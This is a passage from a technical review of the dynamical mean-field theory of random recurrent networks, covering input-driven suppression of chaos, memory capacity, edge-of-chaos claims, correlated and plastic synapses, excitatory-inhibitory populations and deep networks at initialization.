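$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_j J_{ij}\,\phi(x_j(t)) + \xi_i(t), \qquad \Delta_0 = g^2\langle\phi^2\rangle + A_0,$$

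where $A_0$ is the variance of the input. With or without input, one step multiplies the mean square of a small perturbation by $g^2\langle\phi'^2\rangle$, so chaos begins at

$$g^2\langle\phi'^2\rangle = 1.$$

(The same product determines whether gradients explode in deep networks.)

Haruna and Nakajima (2019), in *Optimal short-term memory before the edge of chaos*, used the error-function nonlinearity, for which both averages have a closed form:

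$$\langle\phi'^2\rangle = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\pi\Delta_0}}, \qquad \langle\phi^2\rangle = \frac4\pi\arctan\sqrt{1+\pi\Delta_0}-1.$$

When $g^2 = 1.64$ and there is no input, $\Delta_0 = 0.44$ and the average squared slope is 0.65. The product of $g^2$ and the average squared slope is 1.06, and the network is chaotic with $\lambda = 0.03$ per step. An input with variance 0.04 raises $\Delta_0$ to 0.54 and lowers the average squared slope to 0.61. The product falls to 1.00, and the network is no longer chaotic. The input itself supplies less than half of the added variance, and the rest comes from the other neurons, which also fluctuate more.

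Even weak inputs raise the onset substantially, from $g^2 = 1$ without input to about 1.39, 1.50 and 1.64 for input variances of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. Expanding the equations for small $A_0$ gives $g^2 - 1 \approx (3\pi A_0/2)^{1/3}$, so reducing the input variance by a factor of eight only halves the shift.

The numbers also apply to the continuous-time network if each neuron's input is constant in time, because the network then has a fixed point with the same equation for $\Delta_0$ and the same stability condition.

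### The exact condition in continuous time

Schuecker, Goedeke and Helias (2016), in *Optimal sequence memory in driven random networks*, found the onset for the standard network with white-noise input, $A(\tau) = 2q\,\delta(\tau)$. The strength $q$ is the variance that a neuron would have without recurrent connections. White noise gives $\Delta$ a kink at zero lag, where its slope jumps from $q$ to $-q$. In the particle picture, the particle no longer starts at rest. It has kinetic energy $q^2/2$ and must still come to rest at the hilltop at zero, so

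$$\frac{q^2}{2} + V(\Delta_0;\Delta_0) = 0.$$

This fixes the variance.

The earlier argument for chaos from the sign change of $\Delta'$ no longer applies, because with the kink $\Delta'$ jumps at zero lag and does not solve the Schrödinger equation there. Its absolute value is continuous and never changes sign. If the slope of $|\Delta'|$ is continuous too, $|\Delta'|$ is the lowest-energy solution, with energy zero, and $\lambda = 0$. This requires $\Delta''(0^+) = 0$, and by the stationary equation the onset is at

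$$g^2\langle\phi^2\rangle = \Delta_0.$$

The network is chaotic when the variance of a neuron's recurrent input exceeds the variance of the neuron's state. One can check this by observing the network without perturbing it, because the curvature of the autocorrelation at lags just above zero changes from positive to negative at the transition to chaos.

For $q = 0.125$ and $\phi = \tanh$, chaos begins at $g = 1.48$. The discrete-time condition $g^2\langle\phi'^2\rangle = 1$ is met at about $g = 1.27$, which is only a lower bound on the onset in continuous time. Lyapunov exponents that Schuecker and colleagues measured in networks of 5,000 neurons agree closely with the theory.

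### Local expansion without chaos

Between these two gains, the linearized equation has growing directions at every moment, yet perturbations die out in the long run. For a two-dimensional example, suppose a perturbation grows at rate 0.2 along one axis and shrinks at rate 1 along the perpendicular axis. The perturbation grows if the axes are fixed, but if they rotate at 0.6 radians per time constant or faster, it shrinks at an average rate of 0.4.

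Schuecker and colleagues suggest that input to the network similarly makes the states, and with them the slopes $\phi'(x_j)$, change faster, so the unstable directions change before a perturbation can grow along them. In the Schrödinger problem, the faster decay of the correlations narrows the well and raises its lowest energy. This dynamic suppression of chaos adds to the static effect of the lower slopes.

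The dynamic part depends on how quickly the input varies. *Dynamics of random recurrent neural networks* extends the theory to colored noise and finds that the gap between local instability and chaos depends on the noise's correlation time. The gap disappears when the random input is static.

The same work shows that noise removes the divergence of the network's own correlation time at the transition. For weak noise, the longest correlation time grows as $1/\sqrt{q}$, where $q$ is half the integral of $A(\tau)$, so making the noise a hundred times weaker lengthens this time only tenfold. The exponent is the same for white and colored noise. At $q = 0.125$, the decay time at the onset of chaos is only about four time constants.

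### Periodic input

Rajan, Abbott and Sompolinsky (2009), in *Stimulus-Dependent Suppression of Chaos in Recurrent Neural Networks*, gave each neuron the input $I\cos(\omega t + \theta_i)$ with its own random phase $\theta_i$. By itself, this input would make $x_i$ oscillate with amplitude $I/\sqrt{1+\omega^2}$. The recurrent input adds a Gaussian part to $x_i$. The autocorrelation of this part obeys the same equation as before, except that $C$ now includes the oscillation and is averaged over its phase. In the particle picture, a periodic force acts on the particle.

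The equations have two kinds of solution: periodic activity that follows the input completely, and chaotic fluctuations superimposed on an oscillation. The chaotic solution exists only below a critical input amplitude, and wherever it exists, it is stable and the periodic solution is unstable.

The critical amplitude is lowest at an intermediate frequency. In a network with $g = 1.5$, a time constant of 10 milliseconds and an output function that is asymmetric around zero, an input with amplitude $I = 0.2$ eliminated chaos only between 3 and 7 Hz. At 20 Hz, an amplitude of 0.44 was necessary. The most effective frequency is about twice the inverse of the correlation time of the spontaneous activity. The power spectrum of the spontaneous activity peaks at zero frequency, so this is not a resonance in the usual sense. A larger $g$ makes the chaotic fluctuations faster and stronger, which raises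 both the most effective frequency and the necessary amplitude.

The leak accounts for part of the difficulty at high frequencies because it reduces the oscillation to 62 percent of the input's amplitude at 20 Hz, compared with 97 percent at 4 Hz. Slow input may be less effective because it gives perturbations time to grow along momentarily unstable directions.

Input does not suppress chaos in every network. Takasu and Aoyagi (2023), in *Suppression of chaos in a partially driven recurrent neural network*, gave input to only a fraction of the neurons. When this fraction was below a critical value, no input was strong enough to suppress the chaos. The critical value depends only on the strength of the spontaneous chaos. The input reaches the undriven neurons only through the outputs of the driven ones, which saturate. In spiking networks, periodic input at the network's resonance frequency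 makes chaos much stronger, according to *Boosting of neural circuit chaos at the onset of collective oscillations*. Input can even make networks of gated neurons chaotic.

### Memory for past inputs

A network that forgets its initial state can still retain information about its recent input. One can measure this memory by reconstructing the input from some time ago as a weighted sum of the present states of a few neurons. The memory at that delay is one minus the ratio of the best reconstruction's mean squared error to the input's variance. The memory capacity is the sum of these values over all delays.

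Schuecker and colleagues took as their signal the component of the white-noise input that all neurons share. The rest of the input then acts as noise. For a readout from far fewer than $N$ neurons, the memory at delay $\tau$ and the capacity, both in units of the fraction of neurons read out, are

$$m(\tau) = \frac{2q}{\Delta_0}\,e^{-2\tau}\,I_0\big(2g\langle\phi'\rangle\tau\big), \qquad M = \frac{q}{\Delta_0}\,\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-g^2\langle\phi'\rangle^2}},$$

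where $I_0$ is a modified Bessel function. Without recurrent connections, $M = 1$, because each neuron's leak already stores its recent input. Subtracting this single-neuron part, $q/\Delta_0$, leaves the memory that depends on signals circulating through the network.

| Gain ($q = 0.125$) | Total capacity | Network part |
|---|---|---|
| 1.13 | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| 1.32 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| 1.48 (onset of chaos) | 0.70 | 0.53 |

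The total falls as $g$ increases, but the network part peaks near $g = 1.32$, where the dynamics are locally expansive but not chaotic. Stronger coupling carries the signal further through the network, but it also increases the self-generated fluctuations, which lower the slopes and obscure the signal. The best gain is close to the onset of local instability for short delays and close to the onset of chaos for long delays.

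Schuecker and colleagues attribute the memory benefit to local expansion, but discrete-time results make this less certain. In discrete time, local instability and chaos begin at the same gain, so there is no intermediate regime. Haruna and Nakajima still found that network memory peaks above $g = 1$ and well before chaos. For an input variance of 0.01, their formula gives a memory of 0.87 per readout neuron at the maximum, near $g^2 = 1.05$, and 0.63 at the onset of chaos, $g^2 \approx 1.39$. Two other measures, based on mutual information and Fisher information, peak in the same region. The competition between transmission and self-generated fluctuations therefore seems enough to produce a maximum, with or without local expansion.

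### Do networks compute best at the edge of chaos?

The idea that computation is richest at the edge between order and disorder goes back to Christopher Langton's work on cellular automata, which are grids of simple units with discrete states. Researchers later applied the idea to reservoirs, random networks where training changes only the readout (*Reservoir as a Dynamical System*, 2026). The evidence for it comes from particular tasks, and researchers do not always define the edge in the same way.

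Without input, the network becomes chaotic at a gain $g$ of one. The memory results above support a somewhat higher gain, at which the driven network is still stable. This optimum depends on the setup. Schuecker and colleagues recount that in a discrete-time network with a single weak input, memory is equally good at every $g$ below one, and it peaks near the transition only if the readout is noisy.

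Work on training networks to produce a target signal also supports this. *Taming the chaos gently* found that the root-mean-square error after training was lowest when the initial $g$ was just above one, as it was for an earlier method of this type. Learned feedback suppresses the chaos during such training, so the best gain again describes the network before it is driven.

*Theory of the Edge-of-Chaos Advantage in Quantum Reservoir Computing* (2026) tested quantum reservoirs on tasks that require past inputs. Without interactions, the reservoir failed at every delay because it could not do the nonlinear part of the task. In the chaotic regime, performance fell roughly exponentially with the delay. Here too, the best of the sampled interaction strengths, 0.2, was well below the onset of chaos at around 1.

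Memory capacity also depends on the size of the readout. Takasu and Aoyagi (2025), in *Neuronal correlations shape the scaling behavior of memory capacity*, calculated the capacity for about $\sqrt N$ readout neurons instead of a few. When the readout is very small, capacity per readout neuron is highest near the edge. Each additional neuron contributes less because its activity is correlated with that of the others. The rate of this decline changes steadily with the gain, input strength and noise, without any special behavior at the edge. As linear memory levels off, the larger readout becomes able to compute nonlinear functions of past inputs, which memory capacity does not measure. *Memory capacity of nonlinear recurrent networks* (2025) shows that changing only the scale of the input can give a random nonlinear network any capacity between the theoretical limits, which is another problem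 with the measure.

*Do Reservoir Computers Work Best at the Edge of Chaos?* (Carroll, 2020) gives direct counterexamples from simulated reservoirs of 100 nodes with polynomial nonlinearities. One task was to infer the $z$ variable of the Lorenz system, a chaotic system with three variables, from its $x$ variable. With one set of parameters, the error was lowest just before the reservoir became unstable, but with another it was lowest well before that point. In the second case, as the reservoir approached instability, its Lyapunov exponents overlapped with those of the Lorenz system, the dimension of its activity rose, and its state was no longer a reliable function of the input.

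In another task, which used a three-variable map, the reservoir still followed its input reliably, and the error was again not lowest at the edge. Carroll attributes this to a poor match between the frequencies in the reservoir's activity and those in the target. These reservoirs diverge to infinity instead of becoming chaotic, and Carroll chose their parameters to find cases where the error is not lowest at the edge. The examples therefore disprove the rule that the edge is always best, but they do not show how often it fails in networks with saturating neurons.

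## Networks with correlated, structured or changing weights

In the cavity argument for the standard network, a new neuron disturbs the others through its outgoing weights, and the disturbance returns through its incoming weights. The returning signal vanishes for large $N$ because the two sets of weights are independent. In the cortex they are probably not. Pairs of neurons connect in both directions more often than chance predicts, and the two connections in such a pair tend to have similar strengths. Martí, Brunel and Ostojic (2017), in *Correlations between synapses in pairs of neurons slow down dynamics*, modeled this by giving the two weights of each pair a correlation coefficient $\gamma$:

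$$\langle J_{ij}J_{ji}\rangle = \gamma\,\frac{g^2}{N}.$$

Setting $\gamma = 0$ gives the standard network, $\gamma = 1$ makes the weights symmetric, and $\gamma = -1$ makes every $J_{ij}$ equal to $-J_{ji}$.

### The memory term

The cavity step is the same as before up to the feedback integral, whose kernel is $\sum_{j,k}J_{0j}R^{\phi}_{jk}(t,s)J_{k0}$. Each of the $N$ terms with $j = k$ now has mean $\gamma g^2/N$ times $R^{\phi}_{jj}$, so these terms add up instead of canceling. The terms with $j \neq k$ still have random signs and vanish as $1/\sqrt N$. The effective equation therefore becomes

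$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + \eta(t) + \gamma g^2\int_0^t R^{\phi}(t,s)\,\phi(x(s))\,ds, \qquad R^{\phi}(t,s) = \frac1N\sum_j R^{\phi}_{jj}(t,s).$$

The integral is the memory term. The noise $\eta$ still has covariance $g^2C$, because it comes from the trajectories that the other neurons would follow without the new one.

The function $R^{\phi}$ describes how a neuron's output responds to a small push, and it has to be found self-consistently, like $C$. For a given noise trajectory, let $\chi(t,s)$ be the change in the state $x(t)$ per unit of push at time $s$. Differentiating the effective equation gives

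$$\frac{\partial\chi(t,s)}{\partial t} = -\chi(t,s) + \delta(t-s) + \gamma g^2\int_s^t R^{\phi}(t,u)\,\phi'(x(u))\,\chi(u,s)\,du.$$

The response function of the state is the average $R = \langle\chi\rangle$, and that of the output is $R^{\phi}(t,s) = \langle\phi'(x(t))\,\chi(t,s)\rangle$. In the standard network, $\gamma = 0$, so $\chi$ is $e^{-(t-s)}$ and the response function does not appear in the equation for $x$.

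### A linear example: the semicircle law

Bordelon and Pehlevan solve the equation for $R$ exactly in a linear network with symmetric weights. They leave out the leak, but the calculation is just as short with it. Since $\phi(x) = x$, the two response functions coincide and no longer depend on the noise:

$$\frac{dR}{d\tau} = -R + \delta(\tau) + g^2\int_0^\tau R(\tau-u)\,R(u)\,du.$$

Multiplying by $e^{-(z-1)\tau}$ and integrating over $\tau$ turns the convolution into a product. With $G(z) = \int_0^\infty e^{-(z-1)\tau}R(\tau)\,d\tau$,

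$$zG = 1 + g^2G^2, \qquad G(z) = \frac{z-\sqrt{z^2-4g^2}}{2g^2}.$$

The other root of the quadratic grows with $z$, while $G$ has to fall to zero.

The response of a linear network also follows from its eigenvalues. If $\rho(\mu)$ is the density of the eigenvalues of $J$, then

$$R(\tau) = \frac1N\operatorname{Tr}e^{(J-1)\tau} = \int\rho(\mu)\,e^{(\mu-1)\tau}d\mu, \qquad G(z) = \int\frac{\rho(\mu)}{z-\mu}\,d\mu.$$

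Just above the real axis, the imaginary part of this last integral is $-\pi\rho(\mu)$. Reading it off the solution for $G$ gives Wigner's semicircle law:

$$\rho(\mu) = \frac{\sqrt{4g^2-\mu^2}}{2\pi g^2}, \qquad |\mu|\le 2g.$$

Expanding $G$ in powers of $1/z$ shows what the memory term adds up:

$$G = \frac1z + \frac{g^2}{z^3} + \frac{2g^4}{z^5} + \frac{5g^6}{z^7} + \dots$$

The numbers 1, 1, 2 and 5 count the ways a signal can leave a neuron and return after 0, 2, 4 or 6 steps by retracing every connection in the opposite direction. All other loops cancel. With independent weights the retracing loops cancel too, so $G = 1/z$ and $R = e^{-\tau}$ at every gain.

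At $g = 1/2$, where the upper edge of the semicircle reaches 1 and the silent state becomes unstable, the response decays as $\tau^{-3/2}$ instead of exponentially. Ten time constants after a push, $R$ is 0.024, compared with 0.00005 in a network with independent weights.

For weights that are only partly symmetric, $R$ no longer shows where the silent state becomes unstable. The eigenvalues fill an ellipse that extends to $g(1+\gamma)$ along the real axis, so the silent state loses stability at $g = 1/(1+\gamma)$. Replacing $g^2$ by $\gamma g^2$ in the equation for $R$ shows that the average response starts to grow only at $g = 1/(2\sqrt\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.5$ these gains are 0.67 and 0.71. Between them, individual responses grow, but their signs differ from neuron to neuron, so they cancel in the average.

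Symmetric weights also link the response to spontaneous fluctuations. If every neuron in the stable linear network receives white noise with autocorrelation $2q\,\delta(\tau)$, then $R(\tau) = -\frac1q\,\frac{d\Delta}{d\tau}$ for $\tau > 0$. This is a case of the fluctuation-dissipation theorem, which Zou and Huang use to introduce the relation between response and correlation. One can therefore predict how the network responds to a perturbation by measuring its fluctuations when it is undisturbed. The theorem requires thermal equilibrium, so it does not apply to a network with asymmetric weights.

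### Why the neuron is no longer Gaussian

Only a memory term combined with a nonlinear $\phi$ makes $x$ non-Gaussian, because $\phi(x)$ then appears in the equation for $x$. The standard network has no memory term, so $x$ is a linear filter of the Gaussian noise $\eta$ and is Gaussian even though $\phi$ is nonlinear. In the linear symmetric network, the memory term is linear, so $x$ is still Gaussian.

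If $R^{\phi}$ decays much faster than $x$ changes, the memory term is roughly $s\,\phi(x)$, with $s = \gamma g^2\int R^{\phi}d\tau$, and the neuron behaves as if it had a connection to itself of strength $s$. With $s = 2$, $\phi = \tanh$ and no noise, it would rest at either $1.92$ or $-1.92$. The noise occasionally pushes it from one state to the other, so the distribution of $x$ has two peaks, and the autocorrelation decays only as fast as the neuron switches between the two states.

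In simulations of 10,000 neurons by Martí and colleagues, the chaotic fluctuations slowed down and the distribution of $x$ became increasingly bimodal as $\gamma$ increased. Noise-driven networks in the stable regime also slow down, but less. Their autocorrelation has an exact formula. If the rightmost eigenvalue stays 0.1 below the threshold, the autocorrelation's long-time decay takes 2.3 time constants at $\gamma = 0$ and 4.3 at $\gamma = 0.3$. At $\gamma = 1$ and strong coupling, the activity never reached a steady regime in the simulations. It became slower the longer the network had been running, which physicists call aging. Strong finite-size effects make it hard to determine from simulations whether networks with $\gamma$ slightly below one also age.

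### Solving for C and R by sampling

Without a Gaussian $x$, there is no integral that gives $C$ in terms of $\Delta$. The sampling scheme of Zou and Huang still works, but it now has to update $R^{\phi}$ along with $C$. On a grid of times with step $h$, its steps are:

1. Guess the matrices $C(t,s)$ and $R^{\phi}(t,s)$.
2. Draw many noise trajectories $\eta$ from a Gaussian distribution with covariance $g^2C$.
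3. For each one, calculate the state step by step from $x(t+h) = (1-h)\,x(t) + h\,\eta(t) + \gamma g^2h^2\sum_{s\le t}R^{\phi}(t,s)\,\phi(x(s))$.
4. Along the same trajectory, integrate the equation for $\chi$, using the current guess for $R^{\phi}$.
5. Average $\phi(x(t))\,\phi(x(s))$ over the trajectories to get a new $C$, and $\phi'(x(t))\,\chi(t,s)$ to get a new $R^{\phi}$. Mix them with the old ones and return to step 2.

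By causality, the state at any time depends only on $C$ and $R^{\phi}$ at earlier times, so without the mixing, every pass makes at least one more time step correct, apart from sampling error. One can also skip step 4 and use Novikov's theorem to obtain the response from the correlation between the output and the noise. This is simpler to program but needs many more trajectories.

### Neurons with different numbers of connections

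With a single $\gamma$, the memory term slows all neurons equally, but neurons in the same cortical circuit have a wide range of time scales. *Topological Origin of the Diversity of Timescales in Recurrent Neural Circuits* explains this range by letting the number of connections vary across neurons. For a neuron with $n$ connections in a network where the average is $K$, the noise is multiplied by $\sqrt{n/K}$ and the memory term by $n/K$.

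If $\gamma = 0$, neurons differ only in the strength of their noise. Those with more connections fluctuate more strongly, but all neurons have the same normalized autocorrelation. If $\gamma > 0$, highly connected neurons also have a stronger effective self-connection, so they are the first to develop two preferred states. Their stronger noise favors switching between these states, but the barrier grows faster with $n$ than the noise intensity does, so the most connected neurons switch least often and are the slowest.

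In simulations of up to 10,000 neurons, the relative spread of time scales stayed roughly constant as the network grew, but it shrank in networks with independent heavy-tailed weights or with ordinary weights close to the onset of chaos. With a broad distribution of connection numbers and $g = 3$, copies of the same network that started in different states no longer had the same time averages once the degree of symmetry $\gamma$ exceeded about 0.6, because each copy stayed near its own fixed point.

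The same work applies the model to a reconstructed cubic millimeter of mouse visual cortex. Among 1,965 neurons, 0.58 percent of pairs connect in both directions, about eight times the share expected by chance. A model with the measured wiring reproduces the wide range of time scales and the tendency of neurons with more inputs to be slower. The size of $\gamma$ in real cortex is less certain. Martí and colleagues estimated about 0.5 from recordings of neighboring cells. In the mouse reconstruction, the correlation between the presence of a connection and the presence of its reverse is only 0.2. The effective symmetry of a sparse network is this correlation times the correlation between the connections' strengths, so it would be at most 0.2 there.

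### Synapses that change while the network runs

A memory term can also arise when $J_{ij}$ and $J_{ji}$ are independent. Clark and Abbott (2024), in *Theory of Coupled Neuronal-Synaptic Dynamics*, added a changing part to each weight, $W_{ij}(t) = J_{ij} + A_{ij}(t)$, with

$$p\,\frac{dA_{ij}}{dt} = -A_{ij} + \frac kN\,\phi(x_i)\,\phi(x_j).$$

When $k$ is positive, the connection between two neurons strengthens if their outputs have the same sign and weakens if they have opposite signs. This is Hebbian plasticity, and a negative $k$ makes it anti-Hebbian. The changes fade with time constant $p$. Solving for $A_{ij}$ and inserting it into the neuron's input gives the effective equation

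$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + \eta(t) + \frac kp\int_{-\infty}^t e^{-(t-s)/p}\,C(t-s)\,\phi(x(s))\,ds.$$

The kernel contains the autocorrelation $C$ instead of the response function. A single synapse changes very little. In a network of 10,000 neurons, a typical random weight is $0.01\,g$ and a typical change is at most $0.0001\,k$. The changes still add up to an input of order one because they all push the network toward its recent activity.

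For $g > 1$, Hebbian plasticity usually slows the chaos. Slower activity changes the synapses more, which slows the activity further. Anti-Hebbian plasticity pushes activity away from its recent past, which makes it faster and adds an oscillation. Just above $g = 1$, however, weak Hebbian plasticity makes activity faster. To leading order, $g-1$ in the formula for $\Delta(\tau)$ becomes $(g-1)/(1-k)$, so at $k = 0.5$ both the variance and the decay rate double.

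Strong Hebbian plasticity can sustain chaos even below $g = 1$. The activity there is slow, so the memory term acts like a self-connection of strength $kC(0)$. A network with a fixed self-connection $s$ becomes active when $g + s > 1$. At $g = 0.9$, $kC(0)$ must therefore exceed 0.1 in the plastic network, which is impossible when activity is very weak. So chaos appears with a finite amplitude, while the silent state remains stable. In finite networks, such chaos dies out after a time that grows exponentially with $N$.

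Du and Huang (2025), in *Synaptic plasticity alters the nature of chaos transition in neural networks*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They calculated the statistics of the network's fixed points, the states at which its speed is zero, and found that strong Hebbian plasticity makes the onset of chaos discontinuous and lowers the gain at which it occurs. Neither a rule that keeps firing rates near a target nor a simple model of learned feedback changed the location or type of the transition. Their method avoids the two-time equations, but it infers the onset of chaos from fixed points, which the dynamics may not reach.

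Strong enough Hebbian plasticity can make the activity stop changing. Clark and Abbott saw finite networks settle at fixed points after a period of chaos, while plasticity continued. In the standard network all nonzero fixed points are unstable, but here exponentially many are stable, and for very large $k$ there is a stable fixed point for each of the $2^N$ patterns of signs. Without random weights, each unit's state at a fixed point must be $+a$ or $-a$, where $a = k\tanh^3a$. This equation has a nonzero solution only for $k$ above 2.02.

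A different effect occurs at somewhat weaker plasticity, where the activity is still chaotic. Suppose that we halt the plasticity at some moment and leave the weights as they are. Clark and Abbott found three outcomes, illustrated here for $g = 2.25$ and $p = 2.5$:

| Plasticity $k$ | Activity after the halt |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | Chaotic, with no lasting trace of the state at the halt |
| 1.2 | Chaotic, but fluctuating around that state |
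| 1.55 | Settles at a stable fixed point close to that state |

In freezable chaos, the neurons have a stable fixed point nearby at every moment, but changes in the synapses keep moving it. Halting these changes holds the fixed point in place, and restarting them brings back the chaos.

The theory for this uses two copies of the network, one with running synapses and one with halted synapses. Both copies share $J$, so their noises are correlated, and the correlation between their outputs measures how well the halted copy retains a state. Its fixed point is stable if $g^2\langle\phi'^2\rangle < 1$, and is more similar to the states the network would have reached shortly after the halt than to the state at the halt. When Clark and Abbott shuffled the random weights $J$ but left the halted $A$ unchanged, the fixed point disappeared and the neurons became chaotic.

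Clark and Abbott propose freezable chaos as a mechanism for working memory because it can store any state without preparation. However, it holds only one state at a time and requires Hebbian changes that build up and fade almost as fast as neural activity changes. There is experimental evidence for such fast Hebbian plasticity, but the conventional view is that rapid synaptic changes depend only on the sending neuron.

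### Weights with a few dominant patterns

Real wiring also differs from independent weights in ways other than correlations between pairs. The singular value decomposition writes a weight matrix as a sum of components, each of which responds to one pattern of activity and produces another, with a strength given by its singular value. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* applied it to the wiring diagram of 18,028 neurons in the central brain of a fruit fly. The participation ratio of the squared singular values was 0.18 of the number of neurons, compared with 0.5 for independent weights, so fewer components dominate.

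The paper introduces the random-mode model to study the consequences. Its weights are

$$J_{ij} = \sum_{a=1}^{M}D_a\,\ell_{ai}\,r_{aj},$$

where the patterns $\ell_a$ and $r_a$ have independent Gaussian entries of variance $1/N$ and the strengths $D_a$ can follow any distribution. The number of patterns is $M = \alpha N$. It grows with the network, unlike in low-rank networks, where it stays fixed. Two numbers summarize the weights:

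$$g^2 = \alpha\langle D^2\rangle, \qquad r = \alpha\,\frac{\langle D^2\rangle^2}{\langle D^4\rangle}.$$

The first is the usual gain and the second is the effective rank, as a fraction of $N$.

The effective single-neuron equation depends only on $g$ and is identical to that of the standard network. Recordings from individual neurons therefore cannot reveal whether a few patterns dominate the weights. The dimension of the activity can. In the formula for the participation ratio, the quantity in the denominator becomes

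$$C(0)^2+\psi = \iint\frac{d\omega_1\,d\omega_2}{4\pi^2}\;\tilde C(\omega_1)\,\tilde C(\omega_2)\;\frac{1+|K|^2/r}{|1-K|^2}, \qquad K = \frac{g^2\langle\phi'\rangle^2}{(1+i\omega_1)(1+i\omega_2)}.$$

The new term $|K|^2/r$ is positive, so any finite effective rank lowers the dimension. Close to the onset of chaos, the dimension falls by a factor of $1 + 1/r$. The fly's singular values correspond to $r \approx 0.28$, so the dimension would be 22 percent of that of a standard network with the same gain. The effective rank barely affects how fast the dominant activity patterns change. Simulations of 5,000 neurons confirm both results.

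The dimension also falls if some neurons have much larger output gains than others. Rescaling each neuron's recorded activity to the same variance does not fully undo this, because the gains affect the dynamics themselves.

In the fly, the patterns that a component detects and produces also overlap much more than random patterns would. Adding such overlaps to the model brings back a memory term. If neurons have no self-connections on average, the term's leading part is $\gamma g^2R^{\phi}$, as in the network with correlated pairs, and longer loops contribute further parts. The whole memory term vanishes if $J_{ij}$ and $J_{ji}$ are uncorrelated. Strong overlaps of either sign lower the dimension further. However, the model includes only overlaps within a component, and the fly's weight matrix has some complex eigenvalues far from the rest that such overlaps cannot produce.

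### Excitatory and inhibitory populations

All the weights so far have had mean zero. In a network with separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons, the average weights matter too, and a mean of order $1/N$ is enough to give every neuron in a population a common input of order one. Martorell, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *From Chaos to Synchrony in Recurrent Excitatory–Inhibitory Networks with Target-Specific Inhibition*, studied two populations of equal size. Weights from excitatory neurons have mean $J_0/N$ and variance $g^2/N$. Weights from inhibitory neurons have the same statistics multiplied by $-\beta$ if the target is excitatory and by $-\delta$ if it is inhibitory. Their model applies $\phi$ to the summed input, but the inputs themselves obey the equation of the standard network, which leads to

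$$\frac{dx_E}{dt} = -x_E + J_0(m_E-\beta m_I) + \eta_E, \qquad \frac{dx_I}{dt} = -x_I + J_0(m_E-\delta m_I) + \eta_I.$$

Here $m_E$ and $m_I$ are the average outputs of the two populations, and the noises have covariances $g^2(C_E+\beta^2C_I)$ and $g^2(C_E+\delta^2C_I)$. All weights are independent, so there is no memory term.

Silence can become unstable in two ways. If $g$ is large, fluctuations grow while the averages stay at zero. This is asynchronous chaos, the chaos of the 1988 network. If $J_0$ is large, the averages themselves can grow. Near silence $\phi$ is linear, and the average activity grows when $J_0\operatorname{Re}\lambda > 1$, with

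$$\lambda = \frac12\Big(1-\delta+\sqrt{(1+\delta)^2-4\beta}\Big).$$

The type of $\lambda$ determines which states are possible besides silence and asynchronous chaos.

| $\beta$ | $\delta$ | $\lambda$ | Additional states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $0.5$ | Persistent activity and synchronous chaos |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | $0.375 + 0.33i$ | Coherent oscillations, then persistent activity at larger $J_0$ |
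| 1.5 | 1.25 | $-0.125 + 0.48i$ | None |

In persistent activity, the neurons rest at a fixed point with a nonzero average. In synchronous chaos, which lies between this state and asynchronous chaos, neurons fluctuate chaotically around a nonzero average. *Ergodicity Breaking and High-Dimensional Chaos in Random Recurrent Networks* (2025) had already described synchronous chaos in a single population with a positive mean weight. When $\beta = \delta$, the two-population model reduces to that case, with mean weight $(1-\beta)J_0/N$ and weight variance $(1+\beta^2)g^2/N$.

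When $\lambda$ is complex with a positive real part, excitation raises inhibition, which then lowers excitation, and the whole network oscillates. For the second row of the table, the silent network starts to oscillate at $J_0 = 2.7$ with a period of about 7 time constants, or 70 milliseconds if a time constant is 10 milliseconds.

Martorell and colleagues did not find chaos around an oscillating average, although synchronous chaos does occur around a constant one. In networks of 1,000 neurons per population, the largest Lyapunov exponent fell to zero where the oscillations began, as it should for a stable periodic rhythm. They compare this to the suppression of chaos by periodic input, except that here the network generates the rhythm itself. They relied on simulations because their stability theory for chaotic states assumes a steady regime, which an oscillating network does not have. Close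 to the transition from asynchronous chaos, the neurons were only partly synchronized, and their power spectrum still had a broad background beneath the peak of the oscillation.

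## Deep and gated networks at initialization

A deep feedforward network has no loops, but before training it obeys almost the same equations as a random recurrent network. Signals pass through a sequence of layers, and neuron $i$ in layer $l$ has the state

$$x_i^l = \sum_{j=1}^N J_{ij}^l\,\phi(x_j^{l-1}) + b_i^l.$$

Training usually starts from random weights, with variance $g^2/N$, and random biases $b_i^l$, with variance $\sigma_b^2$. If layers are treated as time steps, this is the discrete-time network without a leak, and the biases correspond to its random input. The one difference is that each layer has its own weights, whereas a recurrent network uses the same weights at every step. This simplifies the theory because the states in layer $l-1$ are independent of the weights of layer $l$, so the central-limit argument applies directly.

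### Order and chaos across layers

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, used this correspondence to bring the theory of random recurrent networks to deep learning. For a single input, the variance of the states in a wide layer follows from the variance in the layer before:

$$\Delta_l = g^2\,\big\langle\phi(\sqrt{\Delta_{l-1}}\,z)^2\big\rangle + \sigma_b^2,$$

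where $z$ is a standard Gaussian number. With $\phi = \tanh$, the variance often comes close to its final value $\Delta_*$ within about four layers.

Two different inputs, $a$ and $b$, pass through the same weights and biases. Once both have reached the variance $\Delta_*$, the correlation $c_l$ between their states obeys

$$c_l = \frac{1}{\Delta_*}\Big[g^2\,\langle\phi(x_a)\,\phi(x_b)\rangle + \sigma_b^2\Big],$$

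where $x_a$ and $x_b$ are Gaussian with variance $\Delta_*$ and correlation $c_{l-1}$. Identical inputs stay identical, so $c = 1$ is always a fixed point of this map. For nearly identical inputs,

$$1-c_l \approx \chi\,(1-c_{l-1}), \qquad \chi = g^2\langle\phi'(x)^2\rangle.$$

Similar inputs become more similar from layer to layer if the slope $\chi$ is below one, and separate if it is above one. The edge of chaos, $\chi = 1$, is the same condition as in the driven discrete-time network, and the Lyapunov exponent per layer is $\frac12\ln\chi$. Poole and colleagues call the behavior at $\chi > 1$ transient chaos because it lasts only as many steps as the network has layers.

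Away from the edge, the correlation approaches its final value $c_*$ exponentially, over a number of layers

$$\xi = -\frac{1}{\ln\big(g^2\langle\phi'(x_a)\,\phi'(x_b)\rangle\big)},$$

with the average taken at correlation $c_*$. The table gives this depth scale for the error-function nonlinearity and $\sigma_b^2 = 0.04$.

| $g^2$ | Variance $\Delta_*$ | Slope $\chi$ | Final correlation $c_*$ | Depth scale $\xi$ (layers) |
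|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 1 | 4.4 |
| 1.64 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1 | infinite |
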